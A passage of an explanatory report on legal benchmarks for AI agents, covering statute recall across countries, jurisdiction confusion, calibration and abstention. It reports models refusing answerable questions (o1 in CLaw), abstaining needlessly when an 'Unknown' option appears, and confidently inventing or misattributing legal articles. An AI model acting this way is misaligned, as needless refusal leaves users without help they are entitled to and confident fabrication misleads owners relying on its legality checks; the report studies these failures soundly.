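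A serious weakness of the experiment, which Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so it may sometimes have left out the part that mattered. When they gave the models the full rule and asked them to copy out the relevant clause before answering, accuracy didn't significantly improve for any model, and Qwen's fell by 2.8 points on the cases the change was meant to help. But accuracy on those cases was already above 90%, which left little room for improvement.

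The models are also fairly old and small, and newer ones may follow the text more closely. The results also depend on the type of test. On ContractNLI, where models judge whether a contract supports a statement, Llama 3.3 changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 8% in the main test, so its answers there depended more on the text it was given.

Meta designed Llama Guard to detect unsafe content in fixed categories. When Sadhu and colleagues adapted it to check whether acts complied with rules, it labeled almost all of them compliant.

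### Judging documents against the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) compared models with legal experts. The EU AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and companies can use technical documentation to show that they comply. Real documentation is rarely public, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 extracts about fictional systems, most containing a deliberate, subtle violation. Each extract concerned one of five articles of the Act, covering subjects such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight.

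Three legal experts rated each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten models received the same extracts, the text of the relevant article and similar instructions. The table compares the models' ratings with the experts' median.

| Model | Same rating | Higher than experts | Lower than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
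| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

A model will miss violations if it rates compliance too high and raise false alarms if it rates it too low. GPT-4o matched the experts on 53% of extracts and o3 on 38%, but o3 overrated compliance half as often, so it might be the safer choice for a legality check. Many of the differences from the experts' ratings were small, and some didn't matter, since a rating of 5 instead of 4 still means the system probably complies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts on all but 7 extracts.

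The experts also disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. One extract about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six experts were consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, and leaving them out raised agreement to 0.79. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of a new law that courts have not yet interpreted.

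Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" cut its average overrating from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its ratings then agreed less with the experts' overall. Withholding the text of the Act made GPT-4o more lenient and less accurate. Its ratings still agreed with the experts' more than o3 mini's did, even when o3 mini was given the text, so here too a model could do much of the task without reading the rule.

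### Errors that remain when the right text is supplied

LegalBench and *AIReg-Bench* both give the model the rule in the prompt. *Automated Call for Action* points out that checking a factory's emissions against its permit first requires finding the relevant condition. Ju and Lee measured how much that search matters by giving Qwen3.6-35B exactly the articles in the RegOps-Bench answer key.

Perfect retrieval raised the F1 score for claims from 37.7% with ordinary RAG to 44.0%, which removed only a small part of the measured error. When Ju and Lee added related articles that the answer didn't need, the score fell to 40.9%, and 18% of the citations were wrong. These scores aren't the share of answers that were right, since a true statement can lose marks if the reference answer doesn't include it. Ju and Lee ran the model with extended reasoning switched off, so it may be capable of better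 results.

The model also left out rules that it had been given. When it received only the articles in the answer key, every citation had to be correct, but its F1 score for citations was 83%, which implies that it failed to cite roughly a quarter of the articles. Some of these may have been the unnecessary articles in the key, but when an agent leaves out a rule that applies, the effect is the same as if its search had missed the rule.

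The share of errors that comes from retrieval depends on how many provisions a question needs. Search rarely failed on the HIPAA questions or in Hariri and Ho's LaborBench sample, so most of the mistakes there came from reading and applying the law. On RegOps-Bench, ordinary RAG missed at least one needed article in 61% of questions. A much stronger model didn't make up for this, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same F1 score for citations with ordinary RAG as Qwen (46.2% against 46.7%). A model could decline to answer if it noticed that provisions were missing, and *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests this ability on Korean fire-safety rules.

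## Law outside the United States and in other languages

RegOps-Bench uses Korean rules, and other tests described above used Thai, Mexican, Canadian and Japanese law. Each test covers a single country, so a low score could have several causes. The model may have seen little text about that country's law, handled the language badly, missed a recent change in the law, or applied a better-known country's rule. Translating a question into English helps only if the language is the problem, and naming the country helps only if the model applied the wrong country's law.

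### Chinese statutes

*CLaw*, a benchmark by researchers at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, covers all 306 of China's national statutes. It includes all 424 versions of them, divided into 64,849 entries. In one task, the model received a provision's text with the name and year of the law, and had to give the provision's number. In the other, it received the number and had to recite the text. The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 without search.

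The best model on the first task, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. Two DeepSeek models scored about 56%, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1%. Chinese companies made all four, and every American model scored lower. When models also had to name the right paragraph, their accuracy was about a third as high on average.

The leading models most likely scored higher because they saw more Chinese legal text in training, or saw it more often. Having a Chinese developer doesn't by itself explain a high score, since Qwen scored less than half as much as the other three Chinese models. Refusals also lowered the scores of some American models. OpenAI's o1, which came last, often replied that it could not give the answer.

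The errors in reciting text are more worrying for a legality check. Article 48 of China's 2012 law on entering and leaving the country lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China. When asked for the article, DeepSeek-R1 recited a duty to report to the police after being stranded by a natural disaster or equipment failure. No version of the law contains this duty.

The models ranked differently when *CLaw* tested legal analysis rather than knowledge of article numbers. It gave them 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance and asked them to analyse the main point in dispute. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and GPT-4.1 fourth, while Doubao dropped to seventh. This task was easier than deciding a case, because the prompt included the court's ruling. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers and also took the top two places, but both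 graders produced the same ranking, and their scores broadly agreed with those of legal experts on a sample.

American models also led the Chinese-law part of *DLawBench* (2026), which tests legal consultations where a model has to draw out the facts as well as resolve the issues. Three OpenAI models ranked first to third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth. The advantage of Chinese models in *CLaw* may therefore be limited to reciting statutes, or newer American models may have caught up.

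### Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models without search or other tools, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some models from 2024. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions in Spanish on ten areas of law, and specialists reviewed them. The set had 305 multiple-choice questions, 682 short-answer questions and 55 case problems.

The models' multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% (Gemini), compared with 25% for guessing. When they wrote their own answers, the highest average correctness score was 0.451 out of 1. Two language models, one of them also among the 15 tested, graded each answer by how well its claims matched an expert's, so the score is not the percentage of answers that were right. A separate automatic grader rated 8.8% of a sample of answers useful to a practising lawyer, but human experts rated 41.8%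 of the same answers useful.

On a sample of 350 questions, 53.2% of the 5,140 numbered laws and rulings that the models cited were correct. Another 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. GPT-5.4 was also the grader, but it rated its own answers more harshly than the human experts did.

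Most of the hardest written questions asked for one exact fact. Four of the ten hardest asked for an article of Law 2220 of 2022, which governs conciliation, a way of settling disputes out of court. They asked which articles list a conciliator's qualifications, a conciliator's duties, the duties of conciliation centres, and the matters that people can settle this way. The average score on each was 0.10 or lower. One, as printed, asks only which article of "the law" contains the requirements. If the models received it in that form, they had to guess the statute too, so its score may be unfairly low.

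These scores also measure citation more than compliance. A person who knew what qualifications a conciliator needs could obey the law without knowing that Article 28 lists them. But an agent would need the article number to check its answer, and a wrong number would send it to the wrong text.

Consulting several models did not help much. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, lower than Gemini's score alone. An agent that asked several models about a foreign rule could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

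The models did worst on procedural and administrative law, scoring about 71% on the multiple-choice questions in both subjects, compared with about 80% on labour, tax and civil law. *LEXam* (2025), which tested models on law exam questions, found a similar weakness in public law, which governs dealings between people and the state. With 32 answers to choose from, one model scored 12.4% on public law and 39.6% on criminal law. Permits and licences mostly fall under administrative or public law, so an average across all subjects may overstate how well a model checks them.

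The benchmark's questions all concern Colombia, so it can't show how much harder Colombian law is for these models than American law. A fair comparison would need matching questions about both countries.

### Telling language apart from law

*LEXam* reports that models do better in English than in German, and that the gap widens as the number of answer choices grows. With 32 choices, Gemini scored 49.6% in English and 27.6% in German. The English and German questions in this comparison aren't translations of each other, so they may differ in subject and difficulty. The highest score for any subject is also 49.6%, on interdisciplinary questions. If the English questions are mostly the interdisciplinary ones, the gap may have little to do with language.

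Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, separated the effect of the law from the effect of the language by asking 60 questions about each of two laws, in both Arabic and English. One was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is very widely discussed online. The other was Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, issued in 2021 and amended in 2023. The models, all free to use, could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

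The first two columns of figures show how often each model named the right article when asked which one covers a subject. The last two show accuracy on all questions about both laws, by the language of the question.

| Model | GDPR article | Saudi article | Asked in English | Asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 55% | 64% |
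| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 76% | 65% |

Results differed enormously between the two laws, while the effect of language was small and inconsistent in direction. Because of limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers, 55 of them from Gemini, so Gemini's 40% probably comes from about ten questions. Even so, the gap between the two laws is far too large for chance to explain.

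On questions about the Saudi law that had an answer, 40% of the models' wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The law has 43 articles, so random wrong guesses would come that close only about 15% of the time. The models seem to know roughly how the law is organised but not the exact article numbers, as the prominence effect would predict for a law that appears less often in the training data.

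Curran and colleagues asked every question in English, so language can't explain the differences they found between Los Angeles, London and Sydney. But their scenarios came from an American-leaning Reddit forum and may have suited American law better, even after the researchers removed local terms.

Neither study rules out that language sometimes matters. Alrajeh's questions are short and ask mainly about article numbers, whereas an agent working outside the United States may have to read long provisions in the local language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama and Gemini models on tasks such as classifying and summarising legal text. The models tended to perform better in languages with grammar similar to that of English. Results in English were more stable but not always more accurate.

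### Amended and repealed law

A new statute usually has less written about it than an old one, so the effects of age and scarce text are hard to separate. In Alrajeh's test, the Saudi law is both newer than the GDPR and less discussed. Scarcity seems the better explanation, because the Saudi amendments date from 2023 and the models' training data probably extend beyond that. The Colombian results also suggest that age doesn't fully explain the errors. One of the hardest written questions asked who wrote a 2025 ruling, whose author the models could not have learned, but they did almost as badly on the same question about a 2003 ruling.

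The clearest test would ask about the same statute before and after an amendment. *CLaw* could support this test because it includes all the old versions, but it reports no separate scores for them. Its examples show that models can confuse versions. When asked for a paragraph of the Civil Procedure Law as of June 2017, DeepSeek-R1 recited a provision from a much older version. In another example, the model declined to recite China's revised Company Law of December 2023 because its knowledge cutoff was two months earlier. Declining is the safer error because it signals that the agent needs to look the law up.

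Alrajeh asked models about Article 32 of the Saudi law, which the 2023 amendment repealed. In two of four answers, the models described what the article covers as if it were still in force. Alrajeh also asked which article of the law sets certain deadlines, such as the 72 hours allowed for reporting a data breach. These deadlines appear only in the regulations implementing the law, but six of the nine answers named an article of the law.

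These samples are very small, and the two errors have different consequences. Treating a repealed article as law is a false alarm that an agent can correct by reading the current text. An agent that attributes the 72-hour deadline to the wrong document still knows a deadline exists, but if it checks the article, finds no deadline and stops there, it may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

### Using another country's rule

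People often ask legal questions without saying where they are. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules a model assumes in that case. They gave four American and three Chinese models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country each was about.

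With no further instructions, the models often compared the rules of several countries or gave a general answer. When told to give only one answer, they applied American rules to 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3% of the Chinese ones. The language of the question mattered more than the developer's country. Under this instruction, the Chinese models applied American rules to 81% of the English prompts, and the American models never applied American rules to the Chinese prompts.

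The study doesn't show whether this comes from the training data, later training, or instructions the companies add. Its prompts were also much shorter than most real questions. But an agent is in a similar position to a model told to give one answer, because it has to decide whether to go ahead. An agent working in English for a business in Kenya or India could therefore check a planned action against American law unless it is told where the business is.

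Naming the country seems to solve most of this problem, at least for familiar subjects. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks how the law of China, California or Germany applies to sets of facts that mention no country. For example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on the guardian's approval. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, a legal representative must consent before or after the purchase. The wrong answers included rules from the other jurisdictions.

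The table shows results for six of the 17 models. The first column of figures is for questions about one named country. The others are for a harder task, in which the model had to match each country to one of a list of possible conclusions.

| Model | One country | All three matched | China matched | California matched | Germany matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
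| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 88.1% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% | 47.6% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 77.8% | 66.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can reach plausible legal conclusions but fail to connect them to the right country. Llama's results fit this, since it matched California's rule far more often than China's. But GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually got either all three countries right or none, whereas a model that had confused two countries would still get the third right. Both also scored above 98% when choosing between ready-made sets of conclusions for the three countries. Something other than confusing the countries' laws, perhaps the answer format, probably explains much of their low scores on the matching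 task.

The near-perfect scores on single-country questions also overstate how accurately models answer questions about foreign law in general. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources for it, which removed the questions that current models find hardest. The subjects, such as contracts, consumer protection and family law, are also among the most widely discussed. Even so, the models often failed to cite the right source. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the single-country questions correctly, but the F1 score for its citations was 46%.

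Substitution can also happen when the question names the country. According to Alrajeh, the Saudi law lacks several rights that the GDPR provides, such as the right to take personal data to another company. Some questions were about which Saudi article contains such a right. In 15 answers on subjects with a well-known GDPR article, no model gave the European number. When models invented an article, they gave it a number that exists in the Saudi law. This makes the error harder to notice, because a reader would recognise Article 20 of the GDPR but has no reason to doubt an unfamiliar Saudi article.

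### What an official source recovers

Many governments publish their statutes in a free official database that an agent could search instead of relying on memory. There is little evidence on how much this would help. The Colombian test excluded search. *CLaw* took its texts from China's official database but did not test models that could search them.

*CLaw* describes what happened when two Chinese chatbots used ordinary web search. One question asked for Article 82 of the Securities Law as it stood in August 2014, when it forbade using misappropriated public funds to trade securities. DeepSeek-R1 found a page dated December 1998 and noticed the date, but decided from two other pages that the text was still current. Instead of the prohibition, it returned a rule on the paperwork for company takeovers, which had since become Article 89.

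Doubao made a similar mistake with the Administrative Litigation Law. It returned the text that had been Article 11 in 1989, although a 2014 revision had made it Article 12. The researchers' explanation also seems confused, because it places two different texts at Article 12 of the 2014 version. A program that looked up the law, date and article number in a database of dated versions would have found both texts without a search by meaning. But such a lookup only works when the agent already knows which article it needs.

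Yang and colleagues tested that harder kind of search. Their system identified the country, searched a collection of its laws by keyword and gave the results to the model. This improved the answers in some settings, but gave only limited gains on a score that also requires correct citations. Keyword search is a weak test of retrieval because questions and statutes often use different words, as Zheng and colleagues had found. Training small models on part of the benchmark improved their citations much more than adding search results did. But the training and test questions cover the same 55 legal issues, so the models may have memorised the articles for those issues.

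Alrajeh recommends looking up each cited article number in the official text before showing an answer to anyone. This would take little effort and would expose most of the Saudi errors, but it would not find a rule that the model never mentioned. The 306 statutes in *CLaw* do not include the regulations of China's central government or any local rules, so a legality check that searched only those statutes would also miss any permit requirement set at those levels.

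## Whether models know when they do not know

An agent that doesn't know the law can still avoid breaking it if it recognises that it doesn't know, because it can then search further or ask its owner before acting. This requires the agent to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. It must also abstain when its confidence is low, either by declining to answer or by replying that the available sources do not settle the question.

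### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. The table shows a made-up system that answered 100 legal questions.

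| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 90% | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| Middling | 30 | 60% | 15 | 50% | 10 points |
| Low confidence | 20 | 30% | 6 | 30% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13. This system is overconfident because its confidence is usually above its accuracy and never below it.

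The system can still make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. If it answers all 100, it gets 56 right and 44 wrong. If it abstains on the low-confidence bin, it answers 80 questions and gets 30 wrong, an accuracy of 62.5%. If it answers only the high-confidence bin, accuracy rises to 70% and the number of wrong answers falls to 15, but it leaves half the questions unanswered, including 21 that it would have got right.

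A low ECE doesn't guarantee that this trade-off is available. A system that gave 56% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of 0 on these questions, but its confidence scores would be no help in telling which answers to distrust. To abstain well, a system must tend to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen item from one group (right answers, for example) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen item from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

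### Early models and their confidence

Dahl and colleagues measured calibration on the questions about court cases whose answers they could look up. They could not see the probabilities behind the answers of three of their four models, so they estimated confidence from how consistently each model answered. They asked each question ten more times, at a setting that lets the response vary, and counted how often the model repeated its most probable answer. If nine of the ten responses matched that answer, they counted the model's confidence as 90%.

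They also tried correcting the confidence scores afterwards with a standard rescaling method, which uses known answers to stretch or shrink them.

| Model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 hallucinated least, but it was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its mistakes were more likely to mislead.

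PaLM 2's low calibration error is less impressive than it looks. When asked for the citations of district court cases, it was wrong essentially every time, yet its calibration error was only 0.002. It must have given a different citation at almost every attempt, so its confidence was close to zero, which matched its accuracy. Llama 2, by contrast, denied with complete consistency that any real case in the sample existed, and its calibration error was over 0.99.

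Dahl and colleagues report that calibration was worse for lower courts. Their figures for GPT-4 support this mainly for the question of which court decided a case, which is trivial for Supreme Court cases. GPT-4's calibration error was lower for district courts than for the Supreme Court on whether a case exists, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Its answers about obscure cases probably varied more, which would make inconsistency a slightly better warning of wrong answers about those cases.

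Rescaling reduced all four errors to about 0.05 or less, but for Llama 2 it did so by pushing every confidence score below 0.3. An owner who set a cutoff of 50% would have received no answers.

### Lists that lack the right answer

These models are long out of date, and newer tests check more directly whether a model abstains when it should. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, adapted CaseHOLD, a test built from American court opinions. When a court cites a case, it often states that case's holding in brackets. CaseHOLD removes the statement and asks the model to pick it out from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right, and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

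A pilot study tested GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, on 1,000 items and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. When none of the holdings was correct, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two models designed to output probabilities.

An owner can't rely on a cutoff just because it sounds sensible. The wrong picks had an average confidence of 91%, which is 9 points short of certainty, so at most 30% of them can have had a confidence of 70% or lower. A rule of "abstain below 70%" would therefore have let at least 70% of them through. Demir found that a cutoff of 90% did cut the wrong picks substantially, but he could only know this because he had the right answers. The model's "90" has no fixed meaning outside that model, so it has to be interpreted using a set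 of questions with known answers, which machine learning researchers call labelled data.

Nobody has prepared such a set for much of the law that an agent needs. A cutoff that works for federal case law may be wrong for county ordinances, which the model knows less about. Demir also cites work from October 2026 which found that the calibration of models that give probabilities changes with the wording of the question.

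The main study compared six ordinary language models with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first decision model, Jev, came out in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Accuracy when a right holding is always listed | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
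| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Language | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
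| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

How well a model chose the right holding did not predict how well it recognised that none was right. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on the ordinary test, but pplx-decider picked a holding far more often when none was right. Still, the probability it gave to "none" distinguished items that had a right holding from items that did not, with an AUROC of 0.89, the best of the four decision models. A user with labelled data could therefore have made it more cautious by lowering the threshold for answering "none". With the threshold set so that it wrongly answered "none" as rarely as Gemini did, it recognised 57.7% of the items with no right holding, against Gemini's 62.2%.

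All ten models are cheap, and the language models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The absence is also artificial. Demir points out that in practice a court may have overruled the authority, or the authority may come from the wrong jurisdiction or not exist.

The more dangerous error is also different in a legality check. For a lawyer writing a brief, picking a wrong holding is dangerous, while an unnecessary "none" wastes some time. When an agent reads five retrieved sections to decide whether any of them restricts its act, picking a section that doesn't apply is a false alarm, while wrongly answering "none" means missing a rule. Jev, the most cautious model for a lawyer, would then be the most dangerous, unless the agent treated "none" as a reason to search further.

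Demir reduced wrong citations by accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, agreed. On items kept aside for this test, the rate of wrong holdings fell from 18.4% for Gemini alone to 9.4%, and the share of correct results barely changed. However, the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The best setting depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review, and Demir knows of no estimate of that for legal research.

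To partly get around the shortage of labelled data, Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate Jev's probabilities on 10,000 items without showing it any correct answers. Its ECE fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than Jev's 0.056. But the trained model also picked up Jev's tendency to reject good holdings, and Demir still needed the correct answers to measure its calibration.

### When part of the law is missing

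In a legality check, the missing item is more likely to be a regulatory provision than a court's holding. *Beyond Case Law* covers this situation with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety rules, each of which requires two linked articles to answer. For example, one article classes a floor as "windowless" if its openings total no more than 1/30 of the floor area, but an article of the building regulations sets out how to calculate that area. A question about which measurement to use therefore requires both articles.

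The researchers asked each question with no documents, with both articles, and with only the first. With only the first, the correct answer was "insufficient information", an option the instructions told the model to choose if the evidence fell short.

| Model | No documents | Both articles | First article only (abstaining is right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% |
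| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% |

Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when it had both articles, but when one was missing, it gave unsupported answers to almost half the questions. A developer who compared the two only on complete documents would have preferred Qwen3-32B, even though it was the riskier model.

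Some of these unsupported answers were probably right. The models answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly without documents, so a model that remembered the definition of floor area could choose the correct option and still get no credit. The scoring still makes sense for an agent, which can't check a remembered number against a text it doesn't have. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. The test does not include GPT-4o's successors.

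After the researchers continued training the two Qwen models on legal documents, both became more accurate when given no documents and when given both articles, but they abstained less often when an article was missing. This evidence comes from a single family of models. If the result holds more widely, a specialised legal model could sound more expert but be less likely to abstain when it lacks a provision.

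Missing provisions are also common in practice. The same researchers collected 876 questions that the public had sent to South Korea's fire agency, along with the agency's answers. Their best search method, which follows citations between articles, returned about 75% of the needed articles in its first 50 results, so models given those results would often have only part of the law.

### When the facts are missing

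A question can also leave out relevant facts. A food stall owner who asks whether she needs a permit may not mention that she sells beer, because she doesn't know that it matters. A careful lawyer would ask what she sells. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks hide this problem because experts have already selected and ordered the facts in every question. It cites a Federal Judicial Center survey of American judges and court clerks, who listed missing material facts among the recurring faults in filings by people without lawyers.

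Lou and Shin ran a small experiment that added typing errors and irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 questions from the *LEXam* law exams. The three small OpenAI models tested generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin did not test missing facts, and instead rely on research outside law, chiefly AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests with unanswerable or incomplete questions. According to Lou and Shin, training models to reason at length reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in subjects that the training covered.

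That result is a reason for caution about using the strongest reasoning models for legality checks, but it dates from 2025 and doesn't show how current models behave on legal questions. A plausible explanation is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with a definite answer, so a model learns that enough work always produces one. An agent has an advantage over the chatbots in these tests because it may be able to look up a missing fact, such as the stall's address, in its owner's files, but it still has to notice that the fact matters.

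### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation, which Demir adopts. Models make errors in judging whether a statement is valid, and the errors persist because training and testing reward guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess that might be right always scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model that is only 10% sure gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing.

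A test can discourage guessing by subtracting c points for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a model with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points from a guess. This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%, and with a nine-point penalty, only when it is above 90%.

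Which model does better in Demir's results depends on the scoring. On the version of the test with missing holdings, pplx-decider was 73.1% accurate and Jev 63.9%. But the published percentages imply that pplx-decider gave about 1,360 wrong holdings and Jev about 960, so Jev misled its user less often. Jev would score higher if more than about 1.2 points were deducted for each wrong holding.

Legal benchmarks treat abstention inconsistently. Dahl and colleagues' scoring favours it, since a model that refused every question would score perfectly. Yes-or-no tests such as LaborBench have no separate mark for answering that the sources don't settle the question. Demir recommends publishing, alongside accuracy, how often a model cites an authority when none fits and how often it abstains when one does. For legality checks, those rates would at least show which error a product tends to make.

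The incentive argument is persuasive in theory, but Demir's comparison doesn't prove it, because his two kinds of model differ in more than how their developers scored them. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which returns probabilities, picked a wrong holding almost as often as GPT-6 Luna, which doesn't return them. Language models also don't always guess. Before Demir trained it, Qwen3-8B chose "none" for 58% of the items that did have a right holding.

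### Abstaining because the option is there

Models sometimes abstain for reasons that have little to do with what they know. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Adding the same option to four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects made little difference.

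Relabelling the options A, B and C didn't remove the effect, nor did replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean". One model's output described its choice of "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. When the researchers removed the option to abstain again, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had avoided, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

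The models had scored about 79% on the full set of problems, so the ones they avoided were harder than average for them. They also chose "Unknown" much more often for problems that really had no answer. Their abstentions therefore carried some information, though they abstained far too often. Their explanations were less useful. When asked why they had abstained, at least 94.6% of the time they said the problem was unanswerable.

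The experiment didn't involve law, but "does any rule forbid this act?" has the same form as a true-or-false question. If an agent can't answer "cannot tell", it has to guess. If a developer adds that option, the agent may use it for many acts it could have judged correctly, and an owner who receives many needless queries may stop reading them. The effect shrank in the larger models of Google's Gemma family, so it may be weaker in the most capable systems. A developer would have to test the exact wording on questions with known answers, as with a confidence cutoff.

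### Doubting an answer and doubting a search

Suppose an agent checks whether a city allows a stall on a pavement. If it finds a zoning section but can't decide whether a stall counts as a "structure", the text itself gives it reason to doubt its answer. If the section clearly exempts stalls, the agent can be confident that this section allows the stall. It should still doubt that its search was complete, because the city might require a permit under a chapter it never opened.

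None of these tests measures how well a model judges whether a search was complete. Dahl and colleagues named the case in each question, and Demir supplied the list of candidates. The Korean test comes closest because it withholds a provision that the answer needs, but the article the model receives refers to that provision, so a careful reader can tell that something is missing. When a search misses a permit ordinance, the documents it finds usually don't refer to the ordinance.

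Estimating confidence from how consistently a model answers, as Dahl and colleagues did, could make matters worse, because a model that has never learned of the ordinance may reply "no permit needed" ten times out of ten, which counts as complete confidence. Longer searches may not help. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which leading models became more confident as they received more material, even when it was not enough to answer the question. Agents may also stop searching too early, as the two Deep Research products did in Surani and colleagues' count of federal crimes.

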